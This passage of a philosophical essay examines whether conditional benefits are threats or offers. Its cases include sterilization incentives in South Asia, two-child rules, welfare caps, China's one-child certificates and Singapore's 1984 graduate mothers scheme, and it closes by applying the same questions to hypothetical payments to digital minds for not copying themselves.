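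Suppose the law entitles a destitute woman to 30 kilograms of wheat a month, and an official tells her that she can have it if she is sterilized. She may take this for an offer, particularly if she has never received the wheat before. The argument that he is really threatening her has three premises:

1. She has a claim to the wheat.
2. The condition has nothing to do with the purpose of the wheat, which is to relieve hunger.
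3. If she refuses, she ends up with less than she was owed.

If the baseline is what she is morally entitled to, B is 30 kilograms. She gets 30 if she complies and nothing if she refuses, so she would give up her fertility just to keep what was already hers. If the official promised her 40 kilograms for complying, only the extra 10 would be a reward, and the proposal would be a throffer, which combines a threat with an offer.

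The first and third premises are enough to make the proposal a threat under the moral test. The second is needed only to answer people who deny the first. Many entitlements come with conditions. Someone who refuses to look for work can't complain that she was owed unemployment benefit, because the benefit is for people trying to find a job. The official can't likewise argue that the woman had a claim to wheat only if she was sterilized, because the operation doesn't make her hungrier or the wheat more useful to her.

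He could argue, less directly, that smaller families leave more wheat for everyone. But this kind of argument can connect almost any condition to almost any benefit, so the second premise needs a stricter test. A condition is related to a benefit if it helps identify who needs the benefit or helps the benefit serve its purpose for the person who receives it.

Threatening to withhold wheat from a woman unless she limits her childbearing probably coerces her if the wheat is her only food. Someone who would lose a council seat is much more likely to have a reasonable alternative.

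### When nobody was owed the benefit

The argument is harder to apply to new benefits. If a state creates a grant of 25,000 rupees for parents who accept sterilization, a couple who refuses is no worse off than before, so the first premise looks false.

American courts have faced the same problem with government benefits that nobody has a right to. In *Perry v. Sindermann* (1972), a college teacher said he had lost his job for criticizing the college's governing board. The Supreme Court held that the college could not refuse him a new contract for that reason, even if he had no right to one. But in *Maher v. Roe* (1977), the court let Connecticut pay for poor women's childbirth without paying for their elective abortions. The court reasoned that a woman who wanted an abortion was no worse off than if the state had paid for neither.

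A couple could rely on *Perry* to argue that, although they have no claim to the grant, they do have a claim to fair terms when the government hands it out. Their complaint is real but weaker than the destitute woman's. It is strongest when the condition defeats the purpose of the new benefit, and weakest when the benefit exists only to encourage smaller families, because the condition serves that purpose. The couple would then have to object to the program itself.

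### Saris and wheat in Bangladesh

In the 1980s, Bangladesh paid 175 taka to each person who accepted sterilization. Women also received a sari, and men a lungi, a cloth worn around the waist. Nobody was owed the money or clothing, so the payment was an offer if people who refused it kept their existing health care and food relief.

John Cleland and Parker Mauldin (1991), in *The Promotion of Family Planning by Financial Payments*, defended the payments to clients. They found that people generally chose sterilization voluntarily and after considering the alternatives, although the money contributed to a sizable minority of decisions. They were more critical of the fees for recruiters, which had created a large number of self-employed agents who sought out poor people and promoted sterilization over other methods.

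Betsy Hartmann, the program's best-known critic, points out in *Population Patrol* that adult sons were the only source of financial support in old age. A payment that covered wages, travel and food was worth far less than a son to a couple who would depend on him. This suggests that most people who accepted the payment either wanted no more children or badly needed the money.

The more serious charge, made in *Food, saris and sterilization* (Hartmann and Standing, 1985), is that after the floods of 1984 some local officials withheld relief wheat from destitute women who refused to be sterilized. The pamphlet's back cover describes the women's choice as "sterilize or starve". If this is true, all three premises hold: the women qualified for the wheat because they were destitute, sterilization did nothing for their hunger, and those who refused went without food that the program had meant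 for them. They probably had no reasonable alternative either, so this was coercion by nearly any definition.

Cleland and Mauldin's findings about the cash are compatible with Hartmann and Standing's account of the wheat. Most clients in the country could have decided freely even if officials in a few flooded districts withheld food, and reports from those districts don't show that the 175 taka coerced anyone elsewhere. In a letter published by the Guttmacher Institute, Hartmann and Standing rejected the suggestion that they opposed family planning, and noted that their pamphlet had asked governments to fund voluntary programs.

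### American wheat for India

One government can put similar pressure on another. After the monsoon failed in 1965 and 1966, India depended heavily on wheat from the United States. President Lyndon Johnson stopped making long-term commitments and approved shipments for short periods, a practice known as the "short tether". He wanted India to invest more in agriculture and do more about population growth, and he resented its criticism of the war in Vietnam. Congress then put part of this approach into law with the Food for Peace Act of 1966, which directed the president to consider what recipient countries were doing about food production and population growth.

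By the statistical test, Johnson was threatening India, because earlier agreements had supplied the wheat on easier terms. The moral test is harder to apply, because India had no legal right to American wheat, but a country with a large surplus plausibly owes some of it to people facing famine.

Johnson could also argue that the condition was related to the aid, since a growing population needs more food. But that better justifies asking India to grow more wheat than asking it to prevent births, which would do almost nothing for the next year's food supply. And if India's ministers had refused, drought-stricken villagers in Bihar would have gone hungry. The condition put pressure on the ministers by threatening harm to people who had no part in the decision, much as Singapore's school rule did with parents and children.

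It is unclear how much Johnson's pressure changed India's program. The historian Matthew Connelly, in *Fatal Misconception* (2008), treats it as an important part of India's move toward a more aggressive program. India announced its IUD payments in the middle of the crisis, but Madras had been paying for sterilizations long before Johnson took office.

### Grants for daughters

Several Indian states give money to families with daughters, partly to discourage parents from aborting or neglecting girls, and some of these states require a sterilization certificate. Tamil Nadu has deposited 50,000 rupees for a poor family with one daughter, or 25,000 rupees per daughter for a family with two. To qualify, the family must have no son, and one parent must have been sterilized.

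These grants were new, so couples who did without one lost nothing they already had. The objection is that the condition defeats the grants' purpose of helping girls in need. A girl is at least as likely to need protection from neglect if her parents avoid sterilization, or if she has a brother and may have to compete with him for school fees. A sterilization certificate identifies parents who have finished having children, which is useful to a population program, but it does little to identify the girls who need help.

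Haryana's Devi Rupak scheme, introduced in 2002, aimed to lower births and raise the proportion of girls, but these aims conflicted. It paid couples who stopped at one child or at two daughters, and it paid most for a single daughter, at 500 rupees a month compared with 200 for a single son. S Anukriti (2018) found in *Financial Incentives and the Fertility-Sex Ratio Trade-Off* that the scheme reduced births slightly, mainly by reducing the number of girls. Some couples willing to stop at one child wanted a son, even though a daughter would have brought them more money.

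India's maternity benefit fits the entitlement argument better. The National Food Security Act of 2013 gives pregnant women a right to at least 6,000 rupees, except those who get similar benefits from a government job. The national scheme that began in 2017 paid 5,000 rupees, and only for a first child. It now covers a second child if she is a girl. A woman pregnant with her third child gets nothing from the scheme, although she has a legal claim to the money and needs it for its intended purpose. It is less clear that the government is threatening her. If it limited the benefit to save money, and not to influence how many children she has, it has broken a promise but has not made the kind of conditional proposal that a threat requires.

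### India's two-child rules

Since the 1990s, several Indian states have barred people with more than two children from local office, and some have kept them out of government jobs. The rules don't require anyone to be sterilized, unlike the Emergency, when officials demanded sterilization certificates. But Population Matters, a British group that campaigns for smaller populations, calls the rules "a subtler form of coercion".

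India's Supreme Court upheld Haryana's rule barring people with more than two children from village council office in *Javed v. State of Haryana* (2003). The judges held that standing for a village council is not a fundamental right, and that losing eligibility is "a little price" for having a third child. They also thought the condition was related to the office, because councils help run family welfare programs and their members should set an example.

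Neither point is convincing. A right created by statute can still be a right, as the right to relief wheat would be, and citizens in a democracy have a strong claim to stand for office on equal terms. It may matter that council members set an example, but by the same argument a state could disqualify smokers, since councils also deal with health. The court's view of how much people lose under the rule is more reasonable. Most couples don't plan to run for office and lose little, so the rule hardly ever coerces anyone in Wertheimer's sense, though it can still wrong someone who wants to run.

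In November 2026, two Supreme Court judges came close to making the entitlement argument in the case of Mangala Ingle, whom officials in Maharashtra had removed as head of her village council because she had a third child. Yadav's *Laws penalising having more than 2 children have become irrelevant* quotes them as finding that the rule had little connection with a person's capacity to hold office and that it forces "an unconscionable choice between bearing children and democratic participation". The judges paused the proceedings against Ingle and asked a larger bench to reconsider the *Javed* ruling, which still stands for now.

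The judges also argued that the fear of overpopulation no longer justified such laws, because India's fertility rate had fallen from about 3 children per woman in 2003 to 1.9. This is a good reason for repeal, but it implies that the rules might have been acceptable when fertility was higher. If the rules withhold something people are owed, they wronged candidates in 2003 too, although a serious enough emergency might have justified the wrong.

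States that have dropped their rules mostly cite low fertility. When Telangana's assembly voted for repeal in January 2026, the minister responsible cited a rural fertility rate of 1.7, according to News On AIR's *Telangana Assembly passes Bill abolishing two-child norm for local body elections* (2026). The Andhra Pradesh Gazette (2026) adds that the rule may exclude capable candidates "irrespective of their merit", which is closer to Ingle's complaint.

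| State | What the rule restricted | Position by late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Andhra Pradesh | Local office | Dropped for village and town elections in 2024; bill to remove another election bar in February 2026 |
| Telangana | Local office | Assembly voted for repeal, January 2026 |
| Rajasthan | Local office | Repealed for village councils, March 2026 |
| Madhya Pradesh | Government jobs | Dropped, June 2026 |
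| Maharashtra | Local office and government jobs | In force; office rule before the Supreme Court |
| Gujarat and Odisha | Local office | In force in July 2026 |
| Assam | Government jobs and self-help groups | Strengthened, December 2025 |
| Uttar Pradesh | Local office, government jobs and subsidies (draft only) | Shelved |

Kang, in *Scrapping The Two-Child Norm Will Be Counterproductive For India*, objects that the wrong states are repealing the norm. A Rajasthan minister put the state's fertility rate at nearly 2.0, but the latest official figure was 2.3, while Maharashtra, with a rate of 1.4, is keeping its rule. Kang's figures are correct, but they are poor evidence that the rules work, because fertility is also low in southern states that, as she acknowledges, lowered it through better human development rather than penalties.

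Nirmala Buch, a former civil servant who studied the rules in five states in the early 2000s, recorded cases of politicians hiding children, giving them up for adoption or deserting their wives to stay eligible for office. Khaitan, in *Why avoiding a nation-wide two-child policy is the right decision*, cites experts who feared that a national rule would lead to unsafe and sex-selective abortions. The Supreme Court noted that women are also likely to bear more of the burden, in a ruling covered by Hindustan Times' *Policies need to be in tune with reality* (2026). A wife who holds a seat loses it if she has a third child, even though she may have little say over whether she has one.

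Assam, by contrast, has reinforced its two-child policy. According to Chinmaya IAS's *Assam Govt. Reinforces Two-Child Policy for Jobs and Electoral Participation*, an exam-coaching company's summary, the December 2025 amendment applies to government jobs and to membership of self-help groups, through which village women save and borrow, with relaxations for some communities. A rule like this takes credit away from a woman who already has four children, when it is too late to influence her decision to have them, unless the state exempts births before the announcement.

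### The Uttar Pradesh bill

In July 2021, the law commission of Uttar Pradesh, India's most populous state, published a draft bill that would bar people who broke a two-child limit from local elections, government jobs and government subsidies, according to The Wire's *UP's Draft Population Control Bill Proposes Two-Child Policy, Penalties for Violation*. Couples who kept to the limit would receive rewards, including cheaper home loans, insurance and free education, according to BOOM. Some of the rewards required sterilization.

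The commission sent a revised version to the chief minister that August. The earlier version had limited special benefits for one-child families to those below the poverty line, and the revision extended them to any couple who accepted sterilization. The Hindu reports that 8,200 of the 8,500 public suggestions supported the bill, though people who write to a law commission are not a representative sample of the state. The government never enacted the bill and, according to Kang, had shelved it by July 2026.

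One clause would have limited a household's ration card to four people. The National Food Security Act entitles most cardholders to 5 kilograms of grain per person each month, so the limit would have cost larger families the following amounts:

| Family | Grain owed each month | Grain under the limit | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two parents, two children | 20 kg | 20 kg | 0 |
| Two parents, three children | 25 kg | 20 kg | 5 kg |
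| Two parents, five children | 35 kg | 20 kg | 15 kg |

This clause satisfies all three premises more clearly than the ban on holding office does. The law already gives each person a share, the share exists to feed that person, and a third child needs food as much as the first. A cheaper home loan for small families, by contrast, was a new benefit, so larger families could object only to the terms on which the state offered it. Because one bill included both, supporters could easily describe the whole package as encouragement.

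### Welfare and Norplant in the United States

In 1992, New Jersey became the first American state to adopt a "family cap". Until then, a mother on welfare received up to $322 a month with one child and up to $424 with two. Under the cap, her grant did not increase for a child conceived while she was on welfare. The child could still get Medicaid, the public health insurance for poor people, and the family could get more food stamps. By 2001, 23 states had some form of cap.

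Supporters of the cap said that working parents don't get a raise when they have a baby, so families on welfare shouldn't either. But working parents did get a larger tax exemption. The welfare program was called Aid to Families with Dependent Children, and states had based its grants on the number of people who had to live on them. If the child is the one entitled to the aid, the cap denies $102 a month to someone who had no say in being born. The cap also treats equally poor children differently, since a child born before the mother applied for welfare counts toward the grant.

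Federal courts upheld New Jersey's cap on grounds much like those in *Maher v. Roe*, reasoning that the state had declined to pay for a decision but had not penalized it. This argument is persuasive only if the baseline is no grant for the child. The family was worse off than it would have been under the rules before 1992, or under a grant based on what a poor child needs.

In 1998, Rutgers University researchers evaluating the New Jersey program estimated that births fell and abortions rose among women on welfare. In 2001 the General Accounting Office, which audits federal programs for Congress, reviewed the studies of family caps and concluded that they were too limited to show whether the caps reduced births or affected abortions. If the caps had little effect on either, their main result was to leave poor families with less money. California repealed its cap in 2016 and New Jersey in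 2020.

California's version had an exemption that resembled Singapore's waivers. A family could receive the extra money if the child was conceived despite an IUD, a Norplant implant or sterilization, but not if a condom or pill had failed. A woman who wanted to protect the grant for her next child therefore had a reason to accept sterilization or a method that she needed a clinic to remove.

Legislators in several states also tried to pay for Norplant directly. A Kansas bill of 1991 would have given a woman on welfare $500 to have the implant and $50 a year to keep it. No state enacted such a payment. A few other bills would have made the implant a condition of receiving welfare at all. For a mother with a grant of $400 a month, the two approaches compare as follows:

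| | If she accepts | If she refuses |
|---|---|---|
| Bonus for the implant | $400 a month, plus $500 once | $400 a month |
| Implant required for welfare | $400 a month | Nothing |

The bonus was an offer that a mother could have refused while keeping everything she was entitled to, although it was open to the same objections as Project Prevention's payments. The requirement was a threat to withhold a grant that she qualified for because she was poor.

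### China's one-child certificate

From around 1980, Chinese couples who pledged to stop at one child could receive a certificate that entitled them to benefits, which varied by place. In cities, these often included about 5 yuan a month (roughly 8% of an average urban wage) until the child was 14, and priority for nursery places, medical care and housing. In villages, they might include a larger private plot or an adult's grain ration for the child.

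A couple who declined the certificate and its monthly 5 yuan usually still had no permission for a second child and could face heavy charges if they had one. Accepting therefore mostly meant being paid for something the state already required. In places where local rules allowed a second child, couples who accepted gave up a real choice.

Couples who had a second child after signing usually had to return what they had received. By then, the debt might have grown to several months' pay, which made it harder for them to change their minds. As in Singapore, giving some children priority moved others further back, even though a sick child with siblings has as strong a claim to a doctor as one without.

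The certificate's own effect is hard to measure because China's fertility rate had already fallen from nearly 6 births per woman in 1970 to below 3 by 1979, and because the government introduced certificates together with birth permits and fines. China stopped issuing them to parents of children born from 2016, when it began allowing all couples two children, but existing holders kept their benefits. Since 2025, the government has paid 3,600 yuan a year for each child under three. A certificate holder who wanted a second child may reasonably feel that she gave up more than the allowance was worth, though the government provided what it had promised.

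### Paying for school and vaccination

Governments also attach conditions to welfare payments for reasons unrelated to births. Mexico's Progresa program, which began in 1997, paid poor mothers if their children attended school and the family went for health checks. If it were always wrong to put conditions on benefits, Progresa would be wrong too.

Progresa is easier to defend because its condition serves the purpose of the benefit for the same people, as the stricter version of the second premise requires. The money was meant to help children escape poverty, and going to school helps those children do that. Requiring a hungry woman to be sterilized before she gets food does nothing to relieve her hunger. Parents also give up less by sending a child to school than by not having another, and they can stop sending the child at any time.

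A vaccination trial in rural Udaipur, India, rewarded parents who had their children vaccinated and took nothing away from those who refused. *Improving Immunisation Coverage in Rural India*, by Abhijit Banerjee, Esther Duflo and colleagues (2010), compared villages with no new services, villages with reliable monthly vaccination camps, and villages where the camps also gave parents a kilogram of lentils for each visit and a set of metal plates when the child had every vaccine. The share of young children who were fully immunized was 6% with no new services, 18% with camps alone and 39% with camps and rewards. Parents who didn't want the lentils could still have their children vaccinated free.

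Australia's "No Jab, No Pay" rule is closer to a threat. Since 2016, parents who refuse to vaccinate a child without a medical reason have lost childcare payments and part of a family benefit that they would otherwise receive. Supporters can point out that vaccination protects the child and others at the same nursery, so the condition is related to childcare. It has less to do with the family benefit, and losing that benefit hurts poor families most.

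Even a well-chosen condition can cut off aid to the people who need it most. *Cash or Condition?* (Sarah Baird, Craig McIntosh and Berk Özler, 2011) describes an experiment in Malawi that gave some families of teenage girls money only if the girls attended school, and gave others money regardless. The condition kept more girls in school, but the unconditional payments worked better for reducing early births. Girls who dropped out continued to receive money only in the unconditional group, and they were much less likely to marry or become pregnant than dropouts who received nothing.

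Families that fail a condition lose the benefit, and the loss lasts longer when the condition is a limit on family size. A girl who misses a month of school can go back and qualify for the next payment, but parents who lose grain or welfare because of a third child have no acceptable way to qualify again, and the child will need food for years.

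## Offers that differ by education: Singapore's graduate mothers scheme

Unlike most of India's two-child rules, which set the same limit for every family, the incentives Singapore's government introduced in 1984 depended on a mother's education. The government rewarded university graduates for having more children and offered poor women without school qualifications S$10,000 to be sterilized. Both groups could decline without losing anything they already had, so if the government wronged these women, it did not do so by coercing them.

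### Lee's speech and the measures of 1984

The scheme grew out of a speech that Prime Minister Lee Kuan Yew gave on live television on August 14, 1983. In *Talent for the Future*, Lee (1983) used the 1980 census to show that women with more schooling had fewer children. Among women aged 35 to 39, those with no qualifications had 3.5 children on average, and university-educated women had 1.65. He also cited research by Thomas Bouchard, an American psychologist, on identical twins raised in different families. Lee took it to show that 80% of a person's performance comes from nature and 20% from upbringing. He concluded that Singapore would become less competent within 25 years unless educated women had more children.

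Lee estimated that Singapore was losing about 400 future graduates a year in this way and recruiting fewer than 80 from abroad. He also blamed men for preferring wives less educated than themselves. About 13.5% of university-educated women were still unmarried after 40.

The government acted the next year. The table lists the main measures as Wee describes them in *Feminist flashpoints in Singapore*. O levels are exams that Singaporeans take at about 16.

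| Measure | Who qualified | Benefit |
|---|---|---|
| School registration | Graduate mothers with at least three children | Priority at the primary school they chose |
| Tax relief | Married women with at least five O-level passes | Large deductions for the first three children |
| Matchmaking | Graduates working for the government | Introductions through a new Social Development Unit |
| Sterilization grant | Poor couples with no O-level passes | S$10,000 |

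To get the grant, a woman had to be under 30 and agree to sterilization after her first or second child. Neither she nor her husband could have any O-level passes, and together they had to earn less than S$1,500 a month. Country Studies' *Population, Vital Statistics, and Migration* dates the grant to 1984, and *Uplifting Fertility of Better-Educated Women* (2017), a chapter of Saw's history, reports no changes to the population program between 1975 and the mid-1980s. Rowlands and Regmi place the grant in the Stop at Two campaign of 1972, probably by mistake.

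For a couple at the income limit, the S$10,000 grant was almost seven months' income. The government paid it into the woman's account in the Central Provident Fund, the compulsory savings scheme that Singaporeans also use to buy apartments. She couldn't immediately spend it on food, so it was less likely than India's cash payments to attract hungry people, but it could often cover the deposit on a small apartment.

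A woman who had another child after taking the grant had to repay it with 10% compound interest. After five years she would owe S$10,000 × 1.1⁵, or about S$16,100, nearly 11 months' income for a couple at the income limit. Unless her savings had also grown by 10% a year, she would be worse off than if she had never accepted. She could have another child only if the operation failed or a surgeon reversed it, so she could owe this money because of a surgeon's mistake.

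### Protest and retreat

Many of the angriest critics were graduates, whom the government wanted to reward. The sociologist Lenore Lyons interviewed women in their twenties who resented being called a problem after following official advice to study and work hard. The controversy also led to the founding of AWARE, the women's association.

At the general election of December 22, 1984, the ruling People's Action Party's share of the vote fell from 77.7% to 64.8%, and opposition candidates won two of the 79 seats. openDemocracy's *Regulating sexual citizenship in Singapore* says the party lost votes and some professionals emigrated because of unhappiness with the scheme. Voters had other grievances, including a proposal to make them wait longer for their retirement savings, so it is hard to say how much of the 13-point fall was due to the scheme.

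In 1985 the government abandoned or modified the measures, ending the school priority for graduates' children. By 1986 it had also dropped the payments for sterilization. According to Country Studies, the official reason was that the measures had not led educated women to have more children. But a child conceived because of the school rule would not have started school until about 1991, so officials could hardly have known by 1985 whether the rule worked. The election result probably influenced the decision more.

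The matchmaking continued, and the government later opened it to graduates in private firms and then to people with A levels, the exams taken at about 18. In October 1987, abortion counseling also began to differ by schooling. According to AWARE, married women with fewer than three children received counseling before and after an abortion if they had at least passed the primary school leaving exam. Women with less schooling received it only afterward. The government wanted counselors to discourage abortions, so it apparently cared less about discouraging them among women with little schooling.

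### Unequal shares of public goods

One explanation of why the scheme was wrong is that the government distributed public goods unfairly. Suppose a lawyer and a cleaner each want a place for their child at the same popular school. The lawyer's child gets priority because her mother has a degree and three children. The cleaner pays taxes too, and her child needs an education just as much. Lee had pointed out that an educated mother has more resources to help her children, so by his own account the lawyer's child could more easily manage without the place.

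A mother's degree is a poor measure of her child's ability. Even if able children benefit most from a good school, as a defender of the scheme might argue, the school could identify them by testing.

This explanation fits the sterilization grant less well, because the government offered that money to the poor and excluded graduates. If the only problem were being denied a benefit, graduates would have been the ones with a complaint. The unfairness is easier to see if we compare two women who each have a third child. The graduate gets a better choice of school and a larger tax deduction. The woman without O levels gets neither, and she also gives up the S$10,000 she could have had for stopping at two.

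But the government could have removed this inequality by withdrawing the graduates' rewards and offering everyone the sterilization grant. It could also have kept the grant and given all families with a third child the same help with school and tax. The second remedy would have kept a payment meant only for parents with little schooling, and many people would still have objected to it.

### What the grant implied about people's children

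Those who still objected could say that the government was telling some citizens that their children were worth less to the country than other people's. This judgment applied even to women who turned down the S$10,000 and to people who never received an offer, such as the grown children of parents who had left school at 12.

This explains the graduates' anger better than unequal shares do, since they were getting the larger share. The government gave them tax deductions because it valued them as a source of talented children, which was unflattering. In 1986, Lee was still comparing human inheritance with that of fruit trees and race horses, according to the Los Angeles Times article *Singapore Tries to Help Its Educated Women Trade Spinsterhood for Motherhood*.

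The scheme's rules didn't mention race, but Wee cites the scholars Geraldine Heng and Janadas Devan, who argued that race lay behind Lee's anxiety. The educated women he wanted to have more children were mostly Chinese, and many of the less educated women were working-class Malays and Indians. In 1985, fertility was 1.47 children per woman among the Chinese, 1.92 among Indians and 2.12 among Malays. When Goh Chok Tong introduced the new population policy in 1987, he denied that it was meant to help any racial group grow.

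With the 1984 grant, the government ranked children by their parents' exam results, before anyone knew anything about the children themselves. It can be difficult to tell what an offer implies, but Lee had explained this ranking on television. A government that pays smokers to quit also judges them, but few people consider that an insult, because smoking is a habit and a smoker can agree that it is a bad one.

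### The claim about heredity

Lee's critics also objected that his science was wrong. Wee goes too far in writing that scientists have widely discredited the view that genes play a crucial part in intelligence, and that fraud tainted the twin studies. The fraud accusations concerned an earlier British psychologist, Cyril Burt, and later twin studies have continued to find that genes account for a substantial part of the differences in test scores.

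Lee's reasoning was still weak. A figure of 80% describes how much of the variation among the people studied goes with differences in their genes. It doesn't show that differences in schooling have the same cause, especially in a country where many parents had never had the chance to go to school. Lee himself said that many of the able students of the 1960s and 1970s had parents "who were never educated", and he projected that the share of the population with a secondary education would rise from 13% to 52%, which is too fast for genetic change to explain. He also noted that East and West Germans performed very differently despite having the same genetic makeup.

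Lee could have replied that women under 30 had mostly started school after the government made education universal, so their results were a better guide to ability than their mothers' had been. But some girls still left school early to earn money or look after younger children.

Even if Lee was right about heredity, the grant could have achieved very little. Suppose 1,000 couples a year accepted it and each had one fewer child. Suppose too that these parents scored 10 points below average on an intelligence test, and their children would inherit 80% of the gap and score 8 points below. Singapore had about 42,000 births a year. Without those 1,000 children, the average score for each year's births would be higher by (1,000 × 8) ÷ 41,000, or about 0.2 points. The effect could build up over generations, but better schools would probably do more for the same money.

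*Can Singapore Understand Biology and Economics at the Same Time?*, an economist's post on the blog Bet On It, accepts that people differ genetically but still rejects the policy. It relies on comparative advantage, the principle that people gain by trading even when one of them is better at everything. A surgeon who cleans faster than any cleaner still gains by paying someone else to clean. So people with less ability don't necessarily make everyone else poorer, although the argument omits what they might cost in public services.

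Whether the heredity claim was true matters less to the moral question than the public debate suggested. Even if it had been true, the cleaner's child would have been equally entitled to a school place, and telling her parents that the country wanted fewer children like her would still have been an insult. The policy is harder to excuse because the claim was weak, so the government insulted people with little chance of gaining anything.

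### Offering the same grant to everyone

Suppose the government had offered S$10,000 to any woman under 30 who accepted sterilization after her first or second child, whatever her income or schooling. The rules would no longer have treated some women's children as more desirable than others', but much the same women might have accepted.

In the table, three couples want another child equally, meaning each would give up the chance to have one in exchange for eight months' income.

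| Joint monthly income | S$10,000 in months of income | Least the couple would accept | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| S$800 | 12.5 | S$6,400 | Accepts |
| S$1,500 | 6.7 | S$12,000 | Refuses |
| S$6,000 | 1.7 | S$48,000 | Refuses |

If every couple thought this way, those earning less than 10,000 ÷ 8 = S$1,250 a month would accept, and everyone else would refuse. The uniform grant would then have the same effect as an income limit of S$1,250, which is lower than the limit the government actually set. The division would be less sharp in practice because couples differ in how much they want another child. To tempt all three couples equally, the government would have to pay in proportion to income and give the richest couple more than seven times as much as the poorest, which taxpayers would also have good reason to oppose.

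Uniform payments can also favor the rich. In 1989 the government announced a S$20,000 tax rebate for fourth children, with no mention of schooling. Even if families could carry the unused part forward indefinitely, a family that owed S$500 a year in tax would need 40 years to use the full rebate, compared with four years for one that owed S$5,000. The childcare subsidy introduced in 1987 had a similar effect. AWARE complained that fees had previously depended on parents' income, and that under the new flat rate better-off mothers paid less than before while poorer ones paid the same. A government that combined a flat sterilization grant with a flat tax rebate could reproduce much of the 1984 scheme without any education requirement.

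Whether the uniform sterilization grant is objectionable depends partly on why the government chose it. One test is how officials would react if many graduates began accepting it. If they would be content, they want fewer births and don't mind whose. If they would withdraw the grant, they chose a flat sum because they expected only the poor to want it, and they share Lee's aim but are less open about it.

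Even if a government has no such aim, only poor couples might accept its offer, because only they need the S$10,000 for an apartment. Nobody has insulted them, but they give up a child they would have wanted to get a home that richer couples can buy anyway. The government could avoid this by helping with the deposit whether or not the woman is sterilized. Couples who still chose sterilization would then be less likely to be doing it for a home.

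Suppose the government offered S$48,000 for sterilization to graduates only. If it explained that rich families use more energy, graduates might feel singled out, but they would have little reason to think that officials considered their children inferior. If it said that graduates raise arrogant children whom the country can do without, the insult would be much like the one in 1984, but it would probably do them less harm because employers and neighbors would still respect them. Poorer taxpayers would have a separate complaint about paying for such a large grant to people who didn't need it.

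### When governments may target benefits

Defenders of the 1984 grant could point out that governments often target benefits, such as scholarships for poor students and subsidized apartments for families below an income limit. Few people think these insult everyone else. Free contraception for people who can't afford it is also targeted, and it gives them a choice that richer people already have.

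This defense works for the grant's income limit, because a couple earning S$900 a month needed help with a deposit more than a couple earning S$9,000. It doesn't work for the rule about O levels, which denied the grant to an equally poor couple if the husband had passed a single exam. That rule makes most sense as a way of selecting parents by their supposed ability.

Another defense of the grant is that women with little schooling had the most children, so a program to reduce births would naturally concentrate on them. That would be a reasonable argument for putting more clinics in their neighborhoods, but it doesn't fit the grant well, because the grant was for women who had only one or two children and the government was at the same time encouraging graduates to have more. According to *Uplifting Fertility of Better-Educated Women*, the measures were meant to influence the quality of the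 population rather than its size.

The defense is strongest for the matchmaking. A graduate who met her husband through the Social Development Unit took nothing from anyone else. The deputy director who called the service humanitarian thought that a child's intelligence came from the home environment, not from genes. Restricting the service to graduates still suggested that other people's marriages mattered less, but that would be a minor complaint without the rest of the scheme.

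Goh's 1987 policy used income instead of schooling as its criterion. He said that successful people without a secondary education should be free to have larger families. Poor parents could hardly share Lee's view of their genes, but they could at least share Goh's concern that children should have a good home. If that was the aim, though, tax breaks were an odd choice because they favored better-off parents.

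Singapore's later support for families has mostly dropped the distinction by schooling. The tax rebates for working mothers introduced in 2004 made no reference to it, as openDemocracy notes. But Wee describes a scheme, Home Ownership Plus Education, in which cash benefits for low-income households still depended on their staying small. The income limit is easy to defend because these families need the money most, but the limit on children is hard to defend because a poor family needs more help with housing and education after a third child.

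## Payments to digital minds for not copying themselves

Digital minds could include advanced AI systems and emulations, which are detailed computer models of human brains. Such a mind might copy itself in minutes. Even a large human family takes decades to grow, so Singapore had time to see the effects of its policies and change them.

Experts disagree about whether any digital minds exist. LessWrong's page on digital minds says that most surveyed experts put the chance of AI with subjective experience by 2050 at 50% or higher. Digital Minds Newsletter's *The Vatican, AI Legal Personhood, and Claude’s Constitution* describes a prize-winning essay by Anil Seth, who argues that consciousness belongs to living things and not to computation. Sekatskaya (2026), in *Against Coercion*, doubts that philosophers and neuroscientists will settle the question soon. Bostrom and Shulman (2023), in *Propositions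 Concerning Digital Minds and Society*, think a computer could be conscious, but that it isn't obvious whether present AI systems are. They find it easier to show that some systems have preferences, because those systems pursue goals. Limiting the copying of software that has no interests wrongs nobody. The harder cases involve a mind that has interests and can understand a promise.

### Why writers expect limits on copying

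The main argument comes from an earlier paper by the same two researchers, *Sharing the World with Digital Minds* (Shulman and Bostrom, 2020). They point out that software can reproduce itself exactly and quickly wherever there is hardware to run it, so a population of digital minds could grow as much within part of a human lifetime as a human population does over centuries. If copying continues for as long as a new copy can earn more than it costs to run, wages will fall toward the cost of keeping a machine running. Those wages might be too low to support humans, or older digital minds that need more hardware.

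Suppose 1,000 digital minds share 100,000 units of compute equally, so each has 100. If one of them copies itself, everyone's share falls to about 99.9, but the mind and its copy have almost 200 units between them. A mind that cares about its copy has a good reason to do this, and so do the other 999. If they all copy themselves once, each has 50 units, and after two more rounds each has 12.5. But this happens only because new copies get an equal share. If a mind had to support its copies out of its own 100 units, the others would lose nothing.

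Welfare payments raise the same problem. If a fund divides $1 million a month equally among 100 humans and 100 digital minds, each gets $5,000. After seven doublings, there are 12,800 digital minds, and each recipient gets about $78. A forum post, *Questions about and Objections to 'Sharing the World with Digital Minds' (2020)*, replies that fairness does not require equal payments, since many countries give disabled people benefits that others don't get. It also points out that Shulman and Bostrom offer little evidence that digital minds would be cheaper to keep alive than humans. The fund could pay each human $3,000 first and split the rest among the digital minds, but they would then get about $55 each, and less with every further doubling.

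Voting is even more vulnerable to copying. If each copy had a vote, a mind that doubled 14 times would have 16,384 votes, enough to outvote a town of 10,000 people. Shulman and Bostrom suggest that a mind might have to share its one vote with its copies.

To test whether limits on digital minds copying themselves are fair, Bostrom and Shulman imagine that people could produce a baby every few minutes by pouring garden waste into a machine. Human societies would surely restrict this, perhaps by making parents post a bond to cover the child's needs or by issuing permits under a quota. In the *Propositions*, they conclude that reproductive freedom must be adapted for AIs. They add that firms and governments may create minds without feeling a parent's sympathy for them, so regulation must also prevent the creation of minds whose lives would not be good enough.

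*AI Rights for Human Safety* (Salib and Goldstein 2026), a law review article, argues that if the aim is to keep humans safe, AIs should have no right to reproduce. The article limits this conclusion to human safety because AIs may have welfare of their own, which would also matter morally. It also cites an argument by Salib that AIs may have reasons not to copy themselves. If so, many payments would go to AIs that never intended to make a copy, much as some men paid for vasectomies in Baroda were not going to have more children anyway.

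These writers propose rules rather than payments, so the payments discussed below are hypothetical. Judging them means applying accounts of coercion that philosophers developed for human beings.

### Who supplies the compute

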